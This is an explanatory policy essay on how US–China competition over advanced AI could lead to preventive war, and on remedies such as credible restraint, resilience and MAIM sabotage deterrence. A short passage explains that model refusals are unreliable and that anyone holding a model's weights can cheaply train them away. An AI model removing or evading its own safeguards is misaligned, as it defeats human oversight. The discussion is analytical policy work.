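# Preventing a US–China Crisis over AI: Policy Advice from Rationalist and Loss-Aversion Theories of War

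## Why a lead in AI could provoke an attack, and two theories of the danger

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and both have nuclear weapons. Scholars of international security have begun to ask whether competition between them over AI could cause a crisis or war, and how governments could prevent it. Their advice draws on two kinds of theory about why states fight. In rationalist theories, governments consistently weigh the harm a war would do and their chances of winning, so they fight only when something prevents a bargain both sides would have preferred. In psychological theories, whether states fight depends heavily on how their leaders experience loss and humiliation. The two kinds of theory lead to different remedies, some of which conflict.

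Suppose a government's intelligence services report that a rival is months away from an AI system that is better than people at nearly all research and engineering, including building the next AI system. The government's own laboratories are two years behind. Its advisers expect the rival to gain an economy and armed forces that nobody else can match, and they see no way to catch up afterwards. The rival has made no threat and moved no troops. But its data centres are in known locations and depend on power lines and a limited number of skilled people. The government could still do them serious damage this year, but by next year it may be too late.

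A preventive attack is one made because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, counts cyberattack, sabotage and assassination among the possible means, as well as missile strikes, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A preemptive attack is one made because the attacker thinks the enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first. In *Preventive War*, Jack Levy distinguishes the two by motive. The preemptor does not want a war but sees no way to avoid one, while the preventer wants to fight soon so as not to fight later on worse terms. Writers on AI often call both kinds of attack "preemptive".

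In the imagined case, the rival is the rising state because both sides expect its relative power to grow. The government considering an attack is the declining state, even if its economy and laboratories are growing too. China would be the declining state in this sense if American laboratories pulled far ahead, even though newspapers usually call it the rising power.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a tense confrontation gains by striking first. The United States and the Soviet Union pursued something close to it in a 1990 joint statement, in which they set out to remove the incentives for a first nuclear strike, chiefly by favouring weapons that could survive one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes its standard for stability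 from that statement.

### Why rational governments would ever fight

War is hard to explain if governments calculate. It destroys lives, money and weapons whoever wins, and both sides know this beforehand. They would do better to agree on roughly the division of territory or influence that the war would produce, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this puzzle to reject several familiar explanations. It is not enough to say that a state expected to gain more than it lost, or that no world government existed to stop it, because neither explains what kept the two sides from reaching a bargain that would have left both better off.

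Fearon found two convincing answers. One is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to exaggerate or conceal them to get better terms. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew from their superior intelligence service and recent military reforms that they had a better chance against Russia than the Russians thought. They would have accepted a compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement of Japanese strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. The same problem can arise with AI. Oscar Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can reveal roughly how large a data centre is, but not what algorithms run inside it or how capable the resulting systems are.

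The other answer is the commitment problem. A bargain fails because one side will have reason to break it once it is stronger. The rising state, while still vulnerable, would gladly promise moderation in return for being left alone. But later it will be able to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. So the declining state discounts the promise and may prefer to fight while its chances are good. Fearon pointed out that the declining state may do this even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, year after year, from a stronger neighbour. It also need not believe that the neighbour has bad intentions. Before 1914, Russia's leaders might sincerely have wished to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans. But as Russia grew stronger, they would have ended up pushing harder there anyway, and everyone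 could see this, so there was little point in proposing the promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when such a situation leads to war. To avoid an attack, the rising state must give the declining state at least as much as the latter could secure by fighting now. The rising state usually cannot concede this much at once, so it has to spread its concessions over years, during which it becomes better able to stop making them. The declining state can therefore count only on what its rival will still have reason to concede after growing stronger. That may be enough when power shifts slowly, but not when the shift is large and fast compared with what fighting would destroy.

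This can happen even between governments that know everything about each other. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it grew more certain that Hitler's aims were unacceptable. Better information does not help if a state learns that it would rather fight its rival than satisfy it. Powell also showed that preemptive attacks follow the same logic. When striking first confers a great advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its opponent, which is a sudden shift in power. A long-term fear of decline and a short-term fear of surprise attack can therefore reinforce each other in a single crisis.

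Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be the extreme case if it brought a decisive strategic advantage. States that break treaties today risk losing trade and allies. By definition, no such penalty could restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so only goodwill would make it keep its earlier promises. Delaney adds that a guaranteed share of the wealth from a rival's superintelligence would be far more attractive than risking a nuclear war, so the rival's having it is not intolerable in itself, but nobody knows how to provide that guarantee.

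### How leaders experience a coming loss

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. They found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, whereas standard economics assumes people care about where they end up. The reference point is usually what people have now, but it can also be what they had before or had come to expect. Losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, roughly twice as heavily according to Simply Psychology's *Prospect Theory*, a pattern called loss aversion. People also show diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further unit of loss or gain matters less than the one before. Losing a second province, for example, hurts less than losing the first.

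Together, these make people cautious when they stand to gain and reckless when they stand to lose. To someone facing a large, certain loss, a somewhat larger one feels little worse, while even a slim chance of avoiding the loss altogether is very attractive. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* reports an example that Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon used to make this point about leaders. Offered a choice between a sure loss of $890 and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing nothing, most people gamble, although the gamble costs more on average.

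Robert Jervis's *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992) applied the idea to politics, and Levy has applied it to preventive war. Leaders of a declining state tend to conclude that all their options are bad, and people who think this way accept gambles that will probably fail. Levy adds that people discount distant gains more steeply than distant losses, so losses from decline still weigh heavily on their decisions even when they are years away. The standard example is Japan in 1941. A state rarely launches a preventive war against an opponent that is already stronger and pulling further ahead, because it will probably lose, but Japan's leaders did so when they faced a bleak future and dwindling resources.

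Most of the evidence for prospect theory comes from individuals choosing between small sums, which is very different from a cabinet deciding on war. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* offers some evidence about governments. It studied 100 trade disputes that the United States started under Section 301 of its trade law, and found that American policymakers were more resolute when trying to avoid a loss than when seeking a gain. This supports the idea that officials acting for a state are loss-averse, but it doesn't show that they would risk nuclear war to avoid a loss.

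The two theories lead an adviser to different places.

| | Source of the danger | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalist theory | The rising state cannot bind itself to future restraint; each side hides its strength and resolve | Credible commitments, transparency, a lasting share for the rival in the benefits of AI |
| Psychological theory | Leaders see a certain loss or a humiliation ahead and gamble to escape it | Offers framed so that they do not register as losses; protection of the rival's face, its standing in the eyes of others |

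Both theories may be true of the same government. In the imagined capital, the memorandum may be correct that the rival's promises are unenforceable, and the president who reads it may still be more willing to gamble than that justifies. Fearon called irrational causes of war doubtless important, but he wanted the rational case worked out first so that scholars could measure the others against it. He also reported a gap in the evidence for his own theory. If leaders were rationally updating their beliefs about relative strength, diplomatic records should show times when an opponent's firmness made them lower their estimate of their own chances in a war, but he knew of no clear case.

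### How likely is a preventive attack?

Thirty years after posing the puzzle, Fearon returned to it in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He concluded that nuclear weapons will leave the leader in AI with much less to exploit than people fear. They let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so ordinary measures of power matter far less. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, cannot safely depose its regime or even make it stop building weapons. By the same reasoning, an AI-driven boom would not let a country invade or dictate to a nuclear-armed rival.

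AI would change this only if it made possible either a strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both very unlikely. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, against a defender who is free to add decoys. The defence would have to stop missiles and also bombs smuggled across a border or hidden on the seabed. In a confrontation between nuclear states, the weaker side can therefore hold out by accepting more risk, and it will do so if it cares more about what is at stake. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, but he considers such abilities fanciful and complains that debate becomes pointless if people can assume AI will do anything that physics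 allows.

In Powell's terms, Fearon argues that the shift in power between nuclear states will be too small to make war rational. His argument is strongest where a state's survival is at stake and weaker where the stakes are too low for a state to run nuclear risks. He accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize or hold less vital territory, and mentions that better targeting could matter in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also grants that a modest improvement in one side's ability to strike first would be most dangerous in an intense crisis, when each side fears the other's next move. His argument is therefore more reassuring about a deliberate attack in quiet times than about disaster in a confrontation that has begun over something else.

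In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the opposite premise. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the winner of a race to superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, as advocates of an American race believe. A rival then has reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a conventional strike that it hopes to keep limited. Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which the rival would hold back. It might not grasp what is at stake, but in that case there is no race to win. It might not know how close the project is to completion, which seems unlikely given how much electricity, hardware and staff such a project would use. Or it might expect to win the race itself, which requires a contest so close that neither side could slow down for safety without falling behind. The conclusion follows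 if one accepts the premise. Fearon does not, so the two analyses do not strictly contradict each other, but anyone who wants to race because the winner gains a decisive advantage accepts the premise and has to answer the argument.

People disagree widely about the premise. Delaney puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage above 50 percent. A reader who had studied the question replied with a figure below 10 percent. Another expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product from abroad, with military uses that grow too gradually to provoke anyone. These are personal judgements, and no existing data can settle them.

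Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons for and against expecting a lead in AI to provoke an attack. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks innocent. On the other hand, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself at an accelerating rate. Taiwan is an obvious place for a crisis to start, they add, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

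The science-fiction point is getting weaker. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump saying that whoever wins AI wins, and they see the work of AI coding agents as arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. The Cuban missile crisis is a mixed precedent because Kennedy ran the risk, but chose a blockade over an air strike and then made a deal.

The longer historical record is also mixed. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Levy can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was sufficient to cause, and he recalls large shifts in power that passed without an attack. Britain let the United States overtake it, and the United States did not bomb the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programme. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a facility in Syria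 in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Levy expects the motive to be strongest when the shift looks permanent, when it looks fast, or when it carries the rival across a threshold. A government that believed in decisive strategic advantage would see all three conditions in AI. But Levy also observes that a strike is less attractive if the target can rebuild within a few years, as the owners of data centres generally could.

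Nuclear weapons make open war between the United States and China ruinous, but they do much less to deter sabotage. Mueller, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, points out that an attacker would lose very little by using some methods against AI targets, and that threats of retaliation may not deter a government that expects to escape detection. A small, deniable operation is therefore a more plausible first move than a missile strike, though the victim may still identify the attacker and hit back.

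Mueller mainly argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do and how soon they expect it. If so, a frightened government could still attack even if Fearon were right on every technical point. Mueller is fairly hopeful, because fear of a rival produces war only if deterrence also fails, and deterrence usually holds, in part because leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. The psychological theory matters most here, because it predicts that leaders become willing to take such risks once every option looks like a loss. Mueller acknowledges this possibility. He cites Japan in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the AI race would feel something similar.

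Chinese leaders may not see the race that way. Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans get there first because it expects China to put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a powerful AI built by a private company. For a government with this outlook, an attack would be counterproductive and espionage would be a priority. But the outlook depends on China being able to follow. Katzke and Futerman argue that China can keep pace if it can steal the research, but that if American security becomes good enough to stop the theft, Beijing loses one of its main reasons to wait.

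## Making promises of restraint credible

An example shows how a shift in power can make a bargain fail, and how strong a promise would have to be to save it. Suppose two states divide one unit of territory, trade or influence between them every year. Each values a share received next year at 0.9 times the same share received this year, so getting the whole unit every year forever is worth 10 today. If they fight, each side loses 1 from the fighting, and the winner gets the whole unit every year from then on. The rising state proposes the division each year, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war.

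This year the declining state has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it. Next year its chance will fall to 0.2 and stay there, and war will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. The rising state will then have no reason to offer terms worth more than 1, because the declining state would accept 1. The rising state can hand over at most the whole unit this year, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the declining state. It therefore attacks, although neither government has misread the other or hidden anything.

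Both states could do better than war. A guarantee of 0.4 a year would be worth 4 to the declining state, as much as war, and slightly more would make it prefer peace. The rising state would keep about 6, compared with 4 from war. But once it is stronger next year, the rising state could cut the amount to 0.1 a year without provoking a war, and gain 3 by doing so. The declining state will trust the guarantee only if the rising state would lose at least as much as it gained by breaking it.

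The declining state would not need a guarantee if the shift in power were smaller. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.45, war next year would still be worth 3.5 to it, and the rising state would have to keep offering that much. Waiting would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, which is more than fighting now. If its chance of winning fell below about 0.43, the declining state would do better to fight now. These numbers are invented to illustrate Powell's logic.

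### Which signals an aggressor would copy

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise believable if it were the rising state. By restraint they mean deciding not to threaten a rival's survival, even with AI that would make such a threat easy. The United States could keep developing AI and maintain its lead, giving up only the option of using a decisive strategic advantage to destroy or subjugate another country. They leave open how China could make the same commitment.

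A private assurance is easy to give, so a government planning domination would give it too. A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not find it worthwhile. Patell and Guest take four kinds of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek and add a fifth device, the foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of domination.

| Device | When the state pays | Example | Would a state planning domination copy it? |
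|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, but it would keep the promise if the penalty outweighed the gain |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Yes, and it would still go on to dominate |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a nuclear base abroad | Yes, and it would still go on to dominate |
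| Reducible cost | At once, with repayment for good behaviour | Assets left with a third party | Yes, but it would keep the promise if the deposit outweighed the gain |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the option itself | AI that reliably refuses to help attack another country's sovereignty | It would rather fake one |

The answers in the last column come mostly from a formal model in the paper's appendices. In the model, a rising state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a signal, and its rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive conflict, which would hurt both sides. If the rival holds back, the rising state gets a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Only an aggressive state gains from exploiting it, and it gains a great deal.

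Sunk costs do not make promises of restraint credible in this model. Spending money on mobilisation suggests that a government's threat of war is serious, but money spent to back a promise of peace is gone whether or not the government keeps the promise, so it gives the government no reason to hold back later. An aggressive state also gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, because it is protecting its chance to dominate, so it will pay at least as much for the signal. An expense large enough to make the aggressive state prefer an early war would make the restrained state prefer one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

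Tying hands and reducible costs can make a promise of restraint credible even when an aggressive state makes it. If that state would lose more by breaking its word than it would gain from domination, it will behave as a restrained state would. The rival therefore needs to know what that state would lose by breaking its word, but not what it wants. These measures do not normally reveal which kind of state the rival faces, since an aggressive state would also make the pledge or pay the deposit. In the bargaining example, the penalty or deposit would have to be worth at least 3.

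Patell and Guest find one exception, in which tying hands does separate the two kinds of state. An aggressive government might fear that if it bound itself, a rival would catch up while it was barred from using its own advantage. If it feared this more than an early war, it would refuse to bind itself, and the refusal would reveal that it was aggressive.

### Why the penalty may be too small

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that AI makes much worse. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty must still hurt the state after it has gained the advantage. A sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied.

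The usual penalty for breaking a public pledge is audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Penalties from foreign governments would matter little to a state with a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would still lose something by breaking its pledge, since it might prefer being rich and admired through AI to ruling everyone else as a tyrant. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to make a pledge credible.

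The second difficulty is the type-shift problem, which arises because a government's aims can change. An election can bring in people with different aims, and the same people may want more once domination is within reach. Nobody has held such power before, so a rival has no record to show how American officials would use it, and may assume the worst.

The appendices express this as a condition. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, *c* the harm a preventive conflict would do to the rival, and *V* the harm the rival would suffer if dominated. The rival holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c* divided by *V*. If domination would be ten times as bad as a preventive conflict, a risk of more than one in ten that the restrained state will turn aggressive is enough to justify an attack. This assumes that the penalty would not stop a government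 that had already turned aggressive. A penalty large enough to restrain even the worst successor would avoid the problem, but it would be even harder to find.

Mueller notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that foreign observers can nearly always find something a government has said or done that fits their existing suspicions. Racing hard for AI may therefore make reassurance more difficult, but slowing down would not necessarily improve a rival's opinion by much.

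### What Washington could offer

Patell and Guest concede that each of their near-term proposals would probably be too weak alone, so they suggest combining several. One proposal is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their AI to behave. The United States has already accepted this principle in the UN Charter. An AI trained to follow such a specification should refuse to help its own government subjugate another country.

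At present, such a restriction would show intent but would be easy to remove. Developers cannot make refusals fully reliable, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply train the refusals away. Beijing would have to verify that the published model behaved as described and that no unrestricted model was running in a secret data centre. Because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, Beijing would also need assurance that each generation would pass the restriction on. A method for fixing an AI's principles permanently would be dangerous in another way, since developers rely on being able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

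A second proposal is to build the limits into the chips through flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a class of mechanisms that would stop hardware from running AI with particular abilities. Their designers say the technology may need several years of development. The harder problem is that an AI with no obvious military skills could still speed up ordinary research, and an army could turn the results into weapons. Preventing this would mean keeping AI out of much useful science.

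Washington could also use more familiar institutional checks to make its promises of restraint credible. It could appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and require public procedures for changing a model specification. It could stop the Pentagon from placing AI-derived weapons in its most secretive programmes, which only a handful of people in Congress are told about. Congress could also insist that the president consult it before using force, so that a president who broke a promise of restraint would also be defying Congress.

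Legislators would need to draft such a law with AI in mind. A 2014 war powers reform bill, which never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within a week. The rules on covert action leave another gap. In extraordinary circumstances the president can notify only eight leading members of Congress of an operation, and if he gives no advance notice, he need only report it "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a deadline. They also warn that announcing rules for AI-derived weapons might lead Beijing to conclude that such weapons are close.

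None of this imposes a penalty as large as the model requires. Escrow could in principle, because the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. But if it got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest computing power. American AI chips could sit permanently in a country over which Washington had little control, and American companies could use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

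Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. A sum that Congress would accept today might mean little to a country with superintelligence, so Patell and Guest wonder about using assets that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A country able to dominate its rivals might also take the deposit back by force, though it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time to stop the host from destroying the deposit.

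Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and mechanisms that would automatically disable important American assets if the United States struck first. The second idea has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Both ideas depend on a machine correctly identifying the attacker, and either side would have reason to deceive it. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself when it crosses a rival's border, would be easier to design and agree on. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today, and they are not sure that it should.

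### Why partial reassurance may be enough

If a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and that Washington wanted to use it, these measures would probably fail. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain. A rival may doubt that AI can bring such an advantage at all, that the United States is about to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to hold only until then. American policy only has to keep the rival's fears below the level at which it would attack.

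Suppose the declining state in the bargaining example sees a 0.7 chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 0.7 chance that its rival would then obtain it, and a 0.7 chance that the rival would then exploit it. The chance of all three is about 0.34. If all three happen, the declining state's terms next year will be worth 1, and otherwise they will stay at 4. Waiting is worth at most 3.7, so it still attacks. Now suppose that promises and institutional checks reduce only the chance of exploitation, from 0.7 to 0.4. The combined chance falls to about 0.2, waiting is worth up to 4.1, and peace holds even though the declining state still sees a 40 percent chance that its rival would break its word.

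This is the most useful idea in *Demonstrating Restraint*, because it explains how even weak promises can be useful. It also means a promise can stop working if the other estimates rise, for instance after a visible leap in AI capability. Mueller advises the leading country not to overstate what AI will do for its armed forces. He recognises that Washington has limited control over this, since companies and individuals seeking investment have a strong incentive to make bold claims.

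Partial reassurance is least effective at preventing attacks that carry little risk for the attacker. Under the condition in the appendices, the less a rival would lose by attacking, the less doubt about American intentions it will tolerate. An attack that risked nuclear war could be almost as bad for a rival as being dominated, so it would tolerate considerable suspicion before launching one. A rival might lose very little by launching a deniable cyberattack on a data centre, so even a small suspicion could justify it. To prevent sabotage, Washington therefore also needs measures that work even if a rival does not believe its promises.

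### Pledges not to attack, and defences that need less trust

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI programme. Washington could adopt this commitment as official doctrine and be open about its military posture. The two governments could then work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for the pledges to settle much by themselves, but that later measures could build on them.

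Such a pledge has its own commitment problem, because the potential attacker has to keep it. In the first version of the bargaining example, the declining state would gain so much by fighting that its promise not to fight would not be credible. In the version with a small shift, it would keep the promise, but it had no reason to attack anyway. The pledge is more useful against preemptive attacks. A standing rule against attacks on AI programmes, with channels for explaining suspicious activity, might calm a government that feared an imminent strike.

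Mazarr can rely on modest pledges because he expects the shift to be small. He thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many incremental steps. In his view, some fields are too complex for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly, and in others people will still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products, which takes years. He expects no single advance to give one country control over the rest. In February 2026 he wrote that most reports on official thinking in China found no sense of an approaching moment of strategic defeat. He admits that this could change if either side came to expect a sharp threshold.

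Pledges are only one of the four parts of his strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Two others are better intelligence about rival programmes and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base their whole strategy on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. "Rideout" is meant to get the country through the transition without disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

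Resilience needs less trust because it changes what an attack would achieve. Suppose the rising state's spare data centres and quick repairs cut the declining state's present chance of victory in the bargaining example from 0.5 to 0.25. War would then be worth only 1.5 to the declining state, less than the 1.9 it could get by waiting, so it would wait even if it believed nothing its rival said. Better defences on the declining side also help. If that state knows it can cope with its rival's new weapons, its future chance of winning falls less steeply, and it has less reason to attack now.

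Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues describes the drawbacks of protecting an AI industry from attack. A government or company has to pay for protection in advance, even if no attack ever comes, and private firms may refuse to operate less efficiently to guard against a danger they do not believe in. An AI industry also has many weak points, so defending most of them may achieve little if an attacker can strike the rest. Even a small chance of success may tempt a government that has almost nothing to lose by trying. But spare capacity and better protection for data centres threaten nobody, unlike most military preparations. Mueller also wants better ways to trace secret attacks.

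Hardening data centres could be dangerous if it is badly timed. A rival that sees them being moved, duplicated and guarded will know that an attack is becoming less likely to succeed. That is itself a shift in power, and it gives a rival already considering an attack a reason to act before the work is finished. Hardening is therefore safest when it begins early and proceeds gradually, before anyone believes that a decisive advantage is close. Even successful hardening leaves the declining state with 1.9, less than half of what a trusted guarantee would have given it, and no happier about its decline.

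### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes a very different approach. It introduces mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage, from covertly spoiling the training of a model to physically damaging data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. A government that expects rivals to wreck any attempt to gain a decisive strategic advantage may decide not to try. In the bargaining example, this would keep the declining state's chance of winning from falling to 0.2 without anyone having to trust a promise.

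In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney presents the argument as a forecast that great powers, fearing for their survival, will use force to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the same forecast in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whatever anybody advises, so governments should manage that temptation through an orderly system. Rivals would tell each other which activities they considered intolerable, respond to those activities in escalating steps, and eventually agree on inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss assurances, saying that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest reply that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

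Critics doubt the threat is believable. Mazarr, who had earlier criticised the proposal with two RAND colleagues, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects are vulnerable. These projects' data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The two arguments partly concern different tasks. The weaknesses Hendrycks and Khoja describe would let a rival delay a leading project, but Mazarr's objection still holds against the idea that a rival could stop a whole national effort for long.

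It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose acting when AI does research and development on new AI with no human involvement, which they call an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis objected that this process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how large a cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested the limit. However, a cyberattack that blacks out a country is easy to detect, while a rival would need excellent intelligence to know how much of a laboratory's research is still done by people.

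The threat might also fail to deter. Mazarr's RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and his co-authors pointed out that a government loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and if it ignored every warning, its rivals would know what it intended. This is a reasonable case that the threat would cause delay, but it describes a steadily worsening confrontation between nuclear powers.

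The most serious objection is that the system would be unstable. Each side would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes early strikes official policy. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's laboratories in return would not necessarily restore stability. As Mueller observes in Kreps and colleagues, a state that is losing the race may welcome an exchange that damages both programmes, because the leading state loses more.

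Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would endanger peace in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right about where the temptation to act comes from, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a certain kind of project is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has promised nothing. They also say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of mutual assured destruction, because it relies on preventing a project, not on retaliating for an attack. This answers the charge that MAIM is a faulty copy of nuclear deterrence, but it also means they can't use the long nuclear peace as evidence that MAIM would work.

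MAIM and resilience also conflict over how far to protect AI facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because each side's exposure restrains the other. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and defend the projects. Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals, and that deliberately leaving the American industry exposed would be hard to arrange when private companies own so much of it.

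The choice depends mainly on how suddenly power is likely to shift. If a single recognisable leap could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a rival will want a way to stop it, and hardening could look like preparation for the leap. If progress comes in many small steps, no particular moment justifies an attack, and an open threat of sabotage creates a new danger. Resilience is the safer first policy because a government can start on it early, without knowing which of these is true.

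### Does restraint give away a lead for nothing?

Many American critics would reject promises of restraint altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the commentator Frost (2026) argues that China and Russia will not slow their AI programmes because of Western concerns, and will use the technology for espionage, cyberwarfare and military purposes, so unilateral restraint would put the West at a disadvantage and get nothing equivalent in return.

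Frost objects to a slowdown, but Patell and Guest do not propose one. The United States could bind itself not to destroy other countries and still have the best AI in the world and the wealth that came with it. They also argue that restraint benefits America. A preventive war would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won, and they think avoiding one is worth more than keeping the ability to dominate. At times during the Cold War, Washington designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war with the Soviet Union.

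The objection is stronger against particular measures. If the United States kept AI out of research with possible military uses, it would miss discoveries that a rival might make instead, and a government that sent its chips abroad would depend on the host country. Patell and Guest also worry that once a rival knows the United States can bind itself, it may demand more and more commitments. They say that nobody has yet worked out how to limit these to reasonable ones, such as respect for sovereignty.

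In the bargaining example, whether the guarantee benefits the rising state depends on whether the declining state would otherwise attack. The rising state keeps about 6 with the guarantee and would get 4 in a war, so the guarantee is worthwhile if it prevents an attack. If the declining state would have waited anyway, the rising state could have kept at least 8.1 without the guarantee. People who accept Fearon's argument, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that AI will give a country little power over a nuclear-armed rival should therefore be reluctant to concede much for a guarantee. People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage have a stronger reason to make such concessions, although they are often the most eager to race.

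Mutual restraint on AI development is a larger demand, and game-theoretic analyses differ on whether it is rational. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint is the rational choice for each country. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In this version, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game, adding "wonder weapons" or allowing preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. The prospects for cooperation improve when Root includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, though he considers only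 cooperation to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

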